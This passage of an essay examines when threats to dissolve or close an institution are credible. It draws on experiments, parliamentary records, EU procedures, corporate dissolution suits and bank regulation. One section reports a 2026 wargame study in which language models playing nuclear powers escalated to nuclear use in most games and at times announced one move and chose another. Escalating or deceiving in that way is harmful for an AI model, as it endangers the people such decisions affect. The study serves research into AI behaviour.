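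The same three economists later tested a market with more jobs than workers, where a dismissed worker could easily find another job. Firms still got high effort by paying good workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so the threat of dismissal still deterred low effort. This suggests that a powerholder can sometimes strengthen its threat by treating a compliant target well. The experiment does not show that a firm would dismiss the only worker who could keep it running.

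### Fighting for a reputation

The chain-store game adds later opponents, who may learn from seeing an earlier one punished. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one monopolist faced a different potential entrant in each of eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by sharing the market, while "strong" ones always did better by fighting. Selten's backward reasoning implies that a monopolist known by everyone to be weak never fights.

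Many weak monopolists fought every early entrant, even when the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists for them to imitate. Perhaps entrants suspected that some people would fight anyway, and monopolists took advantage of this suspicion. But Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model, so the experiment is better evidence that people will fight for a reputation than that they calculate its value as the model says.

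Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the experiment simplified the players' choices so much that its results are weak evidence about real markets. They also mention a classroom experiment with several markets, in which established firms reached a monopoly only some of the time. The results are also hard to apply to dissolution, because a price war costs much less than dissolution does. The café owner would have to prevent more than nine later violations to justify closing the bakery, but a game with eight entrants allows at most seven later violations.

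### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A newer kind of experiment replaces human participants with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice in advance.

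The games included a form of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more severe one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament were accidents of this kind, in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Despite this risk, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games.

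Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats as well as strikes, for which he could observe the opponent's next move. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. The few actions that succeeded were taken by players that had already shown they would act.

GPT-5.2's record illustrates how a real willingness to act can fail to deter. In games without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did so. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, although it had more nuclear power than they did. When a deadline meant that waiting would lose the game, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. In two of the deadline games, Gemini had pointed to GPT-5.2's history of bluffing shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. GPT-5.2 was prepared to use its weapons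 in extreme circumstances, but its opponents did not expect this, so the weapons had little deterrent effect until it used them.

A powerholder with one target can dissolve it only once, so it cannot easily copy the players whose threats worked. It would need to show that it is willing to punish by acting against other targets or imposing lesser penalties.

Belief in the other side's threats also did not always produce caution. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, but they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, so they can show only that credibility does not guarantee restraint.

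The 25 per cent figure does not show how often threats succeed in general. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory each turn, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that backed down lost territory. Risking nuclear war put no population in danger. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Many of the 268 actions also probably followed earlier threats that had failed, which is the selection problem Fearon identified in records of real crises. Measuring the effect of a nuclear threat would require comparing the opponent's next move with the move it would have made without the threat.

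The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the 268 actions came from only 21 games. Payne warns that this is too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. The results show how three models behaved in one simulation, in which Payne gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

There is some direct evidence that models and people differ. Payne cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario easily swayed them. Unlike the leaders of real governments and companies, those in Payne's simulation also had no staff who could object, leak or refuse an order.

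Payne mentions survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to be more credible because automation reduced human control. This agrees with the theory, but the respondents did not face the threat themselves.

### From players to institutions

The human experiments show that many people will accept a loss to punish unfair treatment, including some who gain nothing from it later. They are less willing when the loss is large compared with the harm it does to the other side, or when the sum being divided is about a year's income. A target would therefore be unwise to assume that a powerholder will always choose the smaller financial loss. But people who reject offers in a laboratory decide alone, within minutes and with their own money, which may not be true of a powerholder.

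A board decides as a group, and Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three playing the ultimatum game offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less. Organisations also take longer to decide, and Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that a delay of about ten minutes made responders much more willing to accept low offers. If anger drives many rejections, a notice period or a round of legal advice may remove much of the willingness to punish that these experiments measured.

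Managers may also have a duty to protect their investors' money, and a 1985 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton hints at how such a duty could matter. Players divided 100 pence, which shrank to 25 if the responder rejected the first offer. The most common opening offer was 50 pence at first, but it fell to 25 when former responders became proposers, as theory predicts for people who care only about money. Falk notes that the instructions had told players they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. The change of roles may have mattered more than the instructions, and Güth and Tietz did not find the same result when they changed how fast the sum shrank. Still, a director whose lawyer tells her to maximise the firm's value has received a stronger instruction than these students had.

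In laboratory punishment games, the same person decides whether to punish, pays for it and experiences the result. Outside the laboratory, other people may influence the decision. Voters may reward a minister for punishing an unpopular company, while the public, rather than the minister, loses the company's services. Shareholders may replace a board that closes a profitable subsidiary or one that lets its managers ignore the rules. The games cannot show which of these groups would prevail.

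The experiments also do not show what happens when the violation is in doubt. A responder can see exactly how much the proposer has offered her, and he cannot sue her for refusing it. The café owner may have to prove that the private orders took place, that the agreement prohibited them and that they justified closing the firm. She might be as willing as any responder to bear a loss and still do nothing because her lawyer thinks she would lose the case.

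## The record of dissolution powers in politics

Some politicians can dissolve a body they work with every day. Parties, courts and voters watch them do it, and the politicians may lose their own posts as a result. They make many of their threats to dissolve it in public, so researchers can count those threats.

### Early elections in Denmark

A Danish prime minister can call an early election without anyone else's consent, so the prime minister is the powerholder and parliament is the target. Prime ministers also depend on parliament, because they usually need other parties' votes to pass laws. They may also lose office in an election. *Dissolution Threats and Legislative Bargaining* (Becher and Christiansen, 2015) offers the best statistical evidence on how prime ministers bargain with such a power.

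Becher and Christiansen studied dissolution threats in Denmark from 1974 to 2011 and knew of no earlier systematic work on them. They define a dissolution threat as a public commitment to call an election unless the legislature does a particular thing, such as passing a tax reform that a pivotal party opposes. They found their cases mainly in newspapers. Their definition leaves out private warnings and elections that a prime minister calls only because the polls look good. It also leaves out every case in which a party gave way before a public threat because it guessed what would happen otherwise, and the power may have had much of its effect in those cases.

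In one model of dissolution threats, a prime minister wants to change a policy and needs the agreement of another party, such as a coalition partner. The value of a threat depends on the government's popularity, its strength in parliament and the time left before the next regular election.

An example with invented numbers shows why the time left before the regular election matters. Suppose the partner holds 30 seats but would win only 20 in an election now, and each seat is worth 1 to it per year. If the regular election is three years away, an early one would leave the partner with 10 fewer seats for three years, a loss of 30. If the tax reform would harm it by 5, it should accept the reform whenever it puts the chance of an early election above 5/30, or about 17 per cent. If the regular election is only three months away, the loss from an early one falls to 2.5, which is less than the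 harm from the reform, so the partner would refuse the reform even if an early election were certain.

The prime minister must also be willing to carry out the threat. If her party has slumped in the polls, she would lose seats too, and the partner can ignore her. If her party is doing well, she has little to lose from an election. A prime minister with a secure majority has less need for threats, because she can pass the reform anyway. Under the model, relatively weak prime ministers are the most likely to exploit good polls, and they will do so long before an election is due.

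The Danish record fits these expectations. Public support for the government predicted dissolution threats, but the relationship depended on the government's strength in parliament and the time left in the term. Prime ministers seem to have made threats when carrying them out would have hurt them least, as the condition *C* < *H* would suggest. They would have had little reason to time threats this way if the threats were only for show. Alternatively, popular governments may make more threats because they attempt bolder reforms and so meet more opposition that is worth threatening.

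This result concerns when prime ministers make threats, not whether the threats work. A party that gives way to a popular government may fear an election, or it may have noticed that voters like the reform. Separating these explanations would require comparing bills that met similar opposition under equally popular governments, some with a threat and some without. Becher and Christiansen also discuss individual cases, which can show how a threat might have worked but not how often threats work.

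Danish parties have good reason to believe that a prime minister will use the power to call an early election. In February 2026 Mette Frederiksen called an election for 24 March, seven months earlier than planned. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Danish Prime Minister calls snap general election* links her decision to Donald Trump's attempt to gain control of Greenland, which she had firmly opposed. But a partner gains nothing by accepting a reform if the prime minister would call an election anyway.

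The power can even harm its holder. Becher (2018), in *Dissolution Power, Confidence Votes, and Policymaking in Parliamentary Democracies*, models prime ministers who may have the power to dissolve parliament, to call a confidence vote on which the government's survival depends, or both. The effects of the two powers interact, and under some conditions gaining the dissolution power leaves a prime minister with a worse policy compromise.

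### Mutual dissolution in Ecuador

Under Ecuador's 2008 constitution, a president who dissolves the National Assembly also cuts short his own term. Ecuadorians call this *muerte cruzada*, or "crossed death", because both the president and the assembly lose their mandates, according to I-CONnect's *La muerte cruzada*. Global Americans' *Muerte Cruzada and Ecuadorian Democracy* says a president can use the power only once, and only in the first three years of his term. The assembly has a matching power to remove the president, and using it also triggers early elections for both.

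Ecuador's president can dissolve the National Assembly on any of three grounds. The first is that he believes the assembly has taken on functions that the constitution does not give it, which requires the Constitutional Court's prior approval. The second is that the assembly has repeatedly obstructed the national development plan without justification, and the third is a serious political crisis and internal unrest. After the dissolution, he can govern by decree on economic and administrative matters for up to six months, under the court's oversight, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Bras de Fer between Ecuador’s Executive and National Assembly*.

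No president used the clause for almost 15 years. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes this to its unpredictable consequences, which fits the view that the clause was a paper right. But Rafael Correa, who introduced the constitution and was president for part of that time, had little reason to use the clause because he had a majority in the assembly. Ecuador Times reports that he described crossed death as an option for his successor if their party lost that majority in 2017. His presidency therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the clause could restrain a hostile assembly.

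Correa's remark also shows how a president's party could gain from a mutual dissolution. A transitional rule barred him from standing in the next regular election, but he could have run again in an early election held after it. The president who signs the decree cuts his own term short, but that may be a small loss if he is willing to make way for someone else.

Guillermo Lasso, who became president in 2021, faced a hostile assembly. He survived an earlier impeachment debate with 12 votes to spare after negotiations, according to Global Americans. Some members may have feared that he would dissolve the assembly and that they would lose their seats. But he could equally have won them over with promises during the negotiations, so his survival is weak evidence that the dissolution power deterred them.

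In 2023 the assembly tried again to remove Lasso, this time over his alleged involvement in an embezzlement scandal. He pledged to dissolve the assembly, but the impeachment went on. By mid-May his removal was almost certain, according to AS/COA's *Timeline* (2023). On 17 May he dissolved the assembly by signing Decree 741, which cited a serious political crisis and internal unrest, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ecuador*. DW's *Ecuador’s president dissolves National Assembly* (2023) describes police and soldiers surrounding the assembly building and letting nobody in. The decree ended the impeachment, and the Constitutional Court accepted, with some caveats, that a president could dissolve the assembly in this way.

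A rough calculation shows why he might have waited so long. Lasso had about 24 months of his term left. If *q* was the chance that the assembly would remove him, he could expect 24(1 − *q*) more months in office by letting the trial continue. By dissolving the assembly he could expect up to six. If he cared only about his time in office, dissolution became the better choice when

24(1 − *q*) < 6,

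or when *q* rose above 75 per cent. While his opponents were still short of votes, carrying out the threat would have harmed him more than facing the trial.

The threat of dissolution should still have deterred the assembly if its members thought ahead and wanted to keep their seats. They could foresee that once they had the votes to remove him, he would have nothing to lose by dissolving the assembly first. The threat was therefore credible at that point, but it didn't stop them.

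Some members may have doubted that the court or the army would support the decree, or hoped to vote before Lasso could sign it. Others may have expected to do well in an early election, so dissolution would have punished them little or not at all. They could have avoided the risk by waiting another year, when Lasso would have lost the power. Their choice not to wait suggests that they did not fear dissolution much, although they may have thought a year was too long to leave him in office.

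The power saved Lasso from removal by impeachment, but his threat to use it had not stopped the assembly from trying to remove him. Future assemblies may take such a threat more seriously, since they now know that a president in serious trouble will carry it out and that the court will probably let him. They may also conclude that he will not use the power until removal is close.

### Dismissing the European Commission

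The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission, the EU's executive, through a motion of censure, but only by removing all the commissioners together. Verfassungsblog's *Von der Leyen Faces the Vote* (2025) calls this power Parliament's ultimate weapon of democratic oversight. Using it would disrupt Parliament's own work, because the Commission drafts the laws Parliament votes on, and much of that drafting could not resume until Parliament approved a new Commission.

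A tenth of the European Parliament's members, currently 72, can submit a motion of censure against the European Commission (European Parliament, *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission*). Passing one is much harder because it takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024). The vote must be public and held at least three days after the motion is announced.

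Only one Commission, led by Jacques Santer, has resigned because of such a motion. It stepped down in March 1999 amid allegations of fraud, before Parliament could hold a formal vote. It had already survived three motions on other subjects (Euronews, 2025). Those votes were a poor guide to whether Parliament would dismiss a Commission, because the allegations of fraud made more members willing to do so.

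Santer's commissioners presumably resigned because they expected to lose the censure vote, though the scandal might have forced them out anyway, as scandals do to ministers whom nobody can formally dismiss. Even if the prospect of censure made them resign, it removed the Commission without deterring the conduct behind the allegations, which had already taken place. The three earlier motions had apparently not made the commissioners careful enough to avoid a fourth.

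Every motion that has reached a vote has failed, most by a wide margin. The table lists eight of these votes. The counts up to 2005 come from Eunews, and the last column leaves out abstentions.

| Vote | Commission president | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | Jacques Delors | 16 | 234 | 5 | 6% |
| July 1991 | Jacques Delors | 8 | 206 | 15 | 4% |
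| December 1992 | Jacques Delors | 96 | 246 | 15 | 28% |
| May 2005 | José Manuel Barroso | 35 | 589 | 35 | 6% |
| July 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| October 2025 (Patriots for Europe) | Ursula von der Leyen | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| October 2025 (The Left) | Ursula von der Leyen | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| January 2026 | Ursula von der Leyen | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

Only 101 members supported the 2014 motion of censure against Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission. Recent motions have done better than most earlier ones, but even the closest got about half the share it needed. Motions have also become more frequent. Verfassungsblog counted 13 formal attempts between 1958 and July 2025, and members then voted on four motions in about six months. The European Parliament's *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission* records that two of these came up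 on the same day, one from the far right and one from the left.

Most of the motions in the table were never serious attempts to dismiss anyone, so the table does not prove that the power exists only on paper. CEPS (2025), a think tank in Brussels, notes that the far right has been the main user of censure motions since the 1990s. With the motions of 2005 and 2014, Nigel Farage and his allies mainly wanted to express discontent and show their voters at home that they were active. CEPS thinks the 2025 motions were meant more broadly to undermine trust in the Commission. A group with these aims can benefit from a motion it knows will fail.

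The list of votes also has the selection bias that Fearon described, because a Commission that expects to lose can resign first, as Santer's did, or avoid a motion by changing policy.

Because the vote is public, follows a three-day wait and requires a two-thirds majority, the large groups can usually work out the result beforehand. Members can support a motion as a protest with little risk of bringing down the Commission by accident. A Commission with the support of the main groups therefore has no reason to fear even a small chance of dismissal over an ordinary dispute. It may still fear losing that support, which could restrain it in ways the votes do not show.

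In January 2026 the European Parliament rejected a motion to dismiss the European Commission, which the far-right group Patriots for Europe had submitted over the signing of a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. Genovese (2026) reports that the day before, members voted for a milder measure, referring the agreement to the EU's Court of Justice, which was a significant setback for the Commission. Enough members objected to the agreement to send it to the court, but far too few wanted to dismiss the whole Commission over it.

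### Article 7 and the withholding of EU funds

Under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, member states can suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously breaches the EU's values, but the country remains in the EU. Politicians and journalists often call this procedure the EU's "nuclear option". The other member states are the powerholder, and the government under suspicion is the target.

EU institutions have started the procedure twice, the Commission against Poland in 2017 and the European Parliament against Hungary in 2018. Neither case reached the sanctions stage, which requires unanimity among the other governments, as LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) explains, summarizing a Euronews report. While both cases were open, Poland and Hungary could each block sanctions against the other.

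The governments that wanted to punish Hungary could not do so if even one other government disagreed, however much they were willing to lose. A target with one dependable ally could therefore estimate its chance of losing its vote as close to zero. This differs from the case of the café owner, who can wind up the bakery but would rather not.

Poland's case closed in 2024, after a coalition led by Donald Tusk had replaced the Law and Justice government and begun to meet the Commission's demands on the independence of judges. It is hard to credit Article 7 with this change, because Law and Justice, which governed for most of the procedure, did not satisfy the Commission, and Tusk's coalition had campaigned against Law and Justice and had its own reasons to undo its policies. The procedure may have helped by drawing attention to the courts, but there is no sign that fear of losing its voting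 rights changed the government's conduct.

In 2022 the EU also suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which support the development of poorer regions. According to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro*, the reasons were weak action against corruption, conflicts of interest and systematic irregularities in public procurement. The member states can withhold this money without unanimity, so a single ally could not protect Hungary. They also lose little by withholding it, because the money stays in the EU's budget, and they can release it once the country has complied. This makes the suspension a good example of a graduated measure.

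Withholding the funds is therefore a far more credible penalty than suspending voting rights, but for several years it did not produce enough change either, and the suspension of funds was still in place when Viktor Orbán's government lost the election of April 2026. The winner, Péter Magyar, had built his campaign on a promise to recover the money. His government then strengthened the authority that monitors corruption, introduced a comprehensive system of asset declarations, gave judges more power to review prosecutors' decisions and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office. According to a government website quoted in Gândul's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde € pentru Ungaria*, this required changes to more than a hundred legal acts.

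The loss of the money may have worked mainly through voters, by helping to replace the government rather than persuading it to comply. A government that profits from weak controls on corruption may prefer to keep them, even if that costs the country billions, because other people bear most of the cost. Those people can vote for an opponent who promises to get the money back.

Hungarians had other reasons to vote against Orbán, so the result alone does not show how much the lost funds mattered. A government elected after a campaign against corruption might also have passed many of the same reforms without any money at stake. The strongest sign that the funds influenced the government is that its reforms came quickly and closely matched the weaknesses the Commission had listed. Hungary notified the Commission of its measures on 9 September, about five months after the election.

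Magyar also wanted to end the Article 7 procedure. In June he said he had agreed with Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, that it should close by the autumn. Her office replied that this would depend on further progress, according to Gândul's *Peter Magyar anunță un acord cu Metsola pentru închiderea procedurii Articolului 7*. So the procedure may have given the new government another reason to reform, even though no one expected it to lose its vote. But wanting to shed a damaging label is different from fearing the sanction, and Magyar had tied many of the reforms to more than €16 billion in suspended EU funds.

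The two measures also differ in how quickly a target can escape them by complying. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that the EU ended the restrictions on 13 October 2026, less than five weeks after Hungary submitted its measures.

The Article 7 procedure was still open then, although Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) had reported in September that Parliament was preparing to end it. Members planned to visit Hungary at the end of October. Some officials thought a decision could follow in December, but Tineke Strik, the Dutch member responsible for the case, expected her report only in early 2027. One of her criteria was the repeal of a law that restricts children's access to books and films about homosexuality and gender transition. The government had not repealed the law or said that it would.

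Closing the case also requires a two-thirds majority, at least 480 of Parliament's 719 members. The centre-right group, to which Magyar's party belongs, has 184 members, and the three groups to its right have almost 200 in total. Even if all of them vote to close the case, they will need nearly 100 more votes from the centre and the left. A government that cannot be sure reform will bring relief has less reason to carry out the reforms its own voters dislike.

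## The record of closing companies and banks

A minority owner of a small private company can be unable to get her money out. The controlling owners may dismiss her and stop paying dividends, and few outsiders will buy shares in a firm that somebody else runs. By the 1980s every American state let such an owner ask a court to dissolve the company in at least some circumstances, such as fraud or a deadlock between the owners. Judges publish many of their decisions in these suits, so researchers can follow what happened to the companies afterwards.

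### Dissolution suits between owners

In 1977 the law professors J.A.C. Hetherington and Michael Dooley traced the outcomes of 54 involuntary dissolution suits decided between 1960 and 1976. Haynsworth (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Involuntary Dissolution Suits as a Remedy for Close Corporation Dissension*, summarises their results and adds later cases. Judges gave the plaintiff no relief in 27 of the 54 suits and ordered dissolution in 16 (17 according to a footnote). But only nine of the companies were liquidated, meaning that their assets were sold and they closed. In about 29 cases (54 per cent), one side bought out the other.

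Companies seldom closed even after a court ordered them to. In 12 of the 17 cases in the footnote, an outsider bought the company or one owner bought out another before liquidation, as theories of renegotiation predict.

However, at most 12 of the 29 buyouts followed a dissolution order, so the order itself cannot explain most of them. Some majority owners may have feared an appeal or another suit. Others may have wanted to be rid of a hostile partner, which Haynsworth counts as a benefit to the company. The figures also omit the price, so they don't distinguish a minority owner who used the suit to get a fair price from one who gave up and sold cheaply.

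About one suit in six ended in liquidation. That risk would deter the baker, but the café owner would not sue, because she would accept a risk of at most 10 per cent. Many people who do sue have less to lose than she has. Haynsworth notes that disputes in these companies often involve inactive shareholders, or the estates and heirs of dead ones. An heir who receives neither a salary nor dividends may be better off with a share of the sale proceeds.

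Liquidation may not hurt the majority shareholders much either. Haynsworth points out that they are often the only buyers for the company's assets, so dissolving the company can reward the people whose misconduct led to the suit.

Haynsworth's own sample consists of 47 cases from 1984 and 1985, including two from Britain. Ten dealt only with technical points. Courts ordered dissolution in ten of the other 37, and 20 led to a buyout that the court ordered or the defendants chose. Only four plaintiffs got no substantial relief. In the earlier study, only three of 54 cases led to a buyout through the court.

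These figures are relevant to the worry that a lesser penalty will replace the larger one. Between the two samples, the share of plaintiffs who got nothing fell from 50 to 11 per cent, but the share who won a dissolution order fell only from about 30 to 27 per cent. Buyouts seem mainly to have replaced rulings that gave the plaintiff nothing. The comparison is rough because 18 of the later cases came from New York, which in 1979 had made these suits easier to bring.

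New York had also given the other owners the right to end such a suit by buying the plaintiff's shares at fair value. This protects them from paying an inflated price to avoid dissolution. Haynsworth warns that it can also take away the plaintiff's bargaining power, even when another remedy would suit her better. The right does not apply when two owners who each hold half the shares are deadlocked. Farrell Fritz's *One 50% Shareholder Wants to Sell or Liquidate the Business* (2018) explains that the court cannot force a buyout in those cases, so unless the owners settle, it must either dissolve the company or refuse. An owner in a deadlock can therefore make a more serious threat, but she is also more likely to end up with no company.

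Some states let the founders give a minority owner her own right to dissolve the company in specified circumstances. Founders often combine this with an option for the other owners to buy her out. Haynsworth mainly objects that the dissolution right can lead to "minority tyranny". His concern resembles that of a café owner who can start a shutdown at will and charge the baker for stopping it.

Published opinions don't include disputes that owners settled before any ruling. Connolly, in *Judicial Dissolution of Corporations, LLCs and LPs*, tells owners facing a "business divorce" that it is usually wise to try to negotiate a buyout or a sale first. Such negotiations had probably failed in the 54 suits, so the suits may understate how often the prospect of dissolution leads to a deal.

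### Arthur Andersen and the fear of charging large firms

Prosecutors have no general power to dissolve a company, but a criminal charge can have the same effect if the company's customers leave. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Investigators found that Andersen staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, describes contentious talks over a guilty plea. When the talks failed, the Justice Department charged the firm itself with one count of obstructing justice.

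Clients deserted Andersen between the charge in March 2002 and the conviction in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. In 2005, too late to revive the firm, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions to the jury had misstated the law, as O'Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S.*

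The charge may not have been the only cause of Andersen's collapse. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non Prosecution Agreements* quotes Samuel Buell, a law professor who helped prosecute the case, describing the firm as "already gravely wounded" by Enron. Still, many lawyers and officials concluded that a charge could be a "corporate death penalty" that would harm innocent employees and investors.

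In a reputation model, punishing one target makes later targets more afraid, but the Justice Department also seems to have learned from Andersen's collapse how much harm punishment could do. It came to rely on deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets certain conditions, such as paying a fine and improving its controls. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes and paid $456 million under one of these agreements. Andersen's disappearance had made it harder to threaten the other large audit firms, because convicting KPMG might have left only three.

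Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that some financial institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. A bank's managers could take this as a sign that the government would not charge their bank.

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested whether convictions destroy companies. He traced what happened to the publicly traded companies in a database of convicted organisations. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of the paper. Of 51 companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, 36 were still trading on the same exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff did not think conviction had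 caused any of the failures.

This is good evidence that most convicted companies survive, but weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict, because prosecutors may have spared the ones most likely to collapse. Andersen was a partnership, so it falls outside the sample. Although none of the 51 companies collapsed, the true risk could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which might worry a prosecutor whose decision could affect thousands of jobs.

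Markoff would still keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, as it threatened Andersen's auditing. He would prosecute more of the rest, and expects this to deter more crime. If he is right that companies usually survive conviction, prosecutors have less reason to hold back than they thought. But conviction is then also a smaller penalty, so its deterrent value depends on fines, lost contracts and damage to reputation.

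Other scholars have argued that deferred prosecution deters less because it lacks the stigma of a conviction. Alexander and Arlen reply that this argument relies on unexamined assumptions. An agreement can require a company to make large payments and admit what it did, and prosecutors who find agreements easy to use can impose them on more companies.

Buell argues that when a company refuses to settle, prosecutors must bring the charge despite its far-reaching consequences, because otherwise companies would face no credible risk of criminal liability. On this view, Andersen's fate gave later companies a reason to settle. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the main arguments for and against the death penalty to the closure of an accounting firm, and also defends the outcome.

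### New York and the National Rifle Association

A powerholder who is willing to dissolve an organisation may still need a judge's consent. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organisation chartered in New York in 1871. She accused its leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives of diverting millions of dollars to themselves and their associates. James needed nothing the NRA supplied, so it had little reason to doubt that she was willing to dissolve it.

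The NRA responded by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and announcing that it would re-establish itself there. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the case in May because he found that the NRA had filed it to gain an unfair advantage over the attorney general.

In March 2022 the New York judge Joel Cohen rejected the attorney general's request to dissolve the NRA but let most of the other claims proceed. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the NRA and its members, and that the attorney general had not shown the kind of public harm that would justify dissolution. He added that closing the organisation could interfere with its members' freedom of speech and assembly, and that less intrusive remedies were available.

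The court later imposed some of those remedies. LaPierre announced his resignation shortly before the trial, and in February 2024 a jury found that he had cost the NRA $5.4 million, about $1 million of which he had already repaid. In July Cohen banned him from paid office at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor, partly because he was concerned that a monitor could interfere with the organisation's speech.

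The power to dissolve charities existed throughout the years of alleged misspending and evidently did not prevent it. Executives who expected any penalty to fall on the organisation would have had little personal reason to fear dissolution. Repayment and a ban from office affected LaPierre directly, while dissolution would also have punished millions of members who had not spent the money.

The decision leaves New York's power usable in some cases. In 2018 the same attorney general's office got the Donald J. Trump Foundation, a small charity with no employees, to agree to dissolve under court supervision. But a large organisation with real activities and many members can now expect a judge to try other remedies first.

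### Why closing a bank can hurt the regulator

Closing a bank can damage the economy that the bank's supervisor is supposed to protect. Depositors may lose money or have to wait for it, and firms that relied on the bank for credit have to find another lender. If the bank's assets must be sold quickly, their prices fall, which weakens other banks that hold similar assets. Customers of those banks may then withdraw their money.

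Closing a small bank in a healthy system usually does only modest harm. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handled 465 bank failures from 2008 to 2012, often takes over a failed bank on a Friday and has it open on Monday as part of another bank. The buyer fills the same role as the café owner's second bakery. A small bank's owners therefore have good reason to believe that the FDIC will take over their bank if it fails.

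The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in 2007 how banks can together weaken the threat of closure. In their "too many to fail" model, healthy banks buy a failed bank when few others have failed. When many fail at once, the remaining buyers have too little money or cannot run the assets as well, so the regulator prefers to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks foresee this and make similar investments, so they are more likely to fail together.

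Suppose two banks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and rescuing a failed bank costs the regulator 5. Closing a failed bank costs 2 if the other bank can buy it and 12 if the other has failed too. The regulator therefore closes a bank that fails alone but rescues both if they fail together.

| | Unrelated investments | Identical investments |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails alone, and the regulator closes it | 9% | 0% |
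| Both fail, and the regulator rescues them | 1% | 10% |
| A given bank survives and can buy its failed rival | 9% | 0% |

A bank that copies its rival gains an extra 9 per cent chance of a rescue but gives up a 9 per cent chance of buying the rival cheaply. It will copy if a rescue is worth more to it than the cheap purchase. Copying leaves each bank's chance of failing at 10 per cent but raises the chance that both fail from 1 to 10 per cent. The regulator would do better if it could credibly promise never to rescue any bank.

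Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to copy other banks, because a large bank may be too important to close even if it fails alone. In a later paper, they proposed lending surviving banks money to buy failed ones. This would make closure less costly when many banks are in trouble and reward banks that avoid failing with the rest.

Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found that governments in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This supports the model's account of how regulators behave, but it does not show that banks chose similar investments in order to be rescued.

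### Rules that require early action

American supervisors delayed closing many insolvent savings institutions in the 1980s. Some of these institutions took large risks with insured deposits because their owners had little left to lose, and the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

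A bank whose capital falls below the required minimum must submit a plan to restore it and faces limits on its growth. Further declines bring tighter restrictions. When tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, drops to 2 per cent of assets or less, the supervisor generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator. It can take another course if it and the FDIC decide that this would better serve the law's purpose.

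The rules combine graduated measures with a trigger that is hard to override. Acting early can also make the power easier to use, because a bank with some capital left is easier to sell. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed without taking more risk to compensate. That would be expected if they feared the restrictions, though the economy was also recovering at the time.

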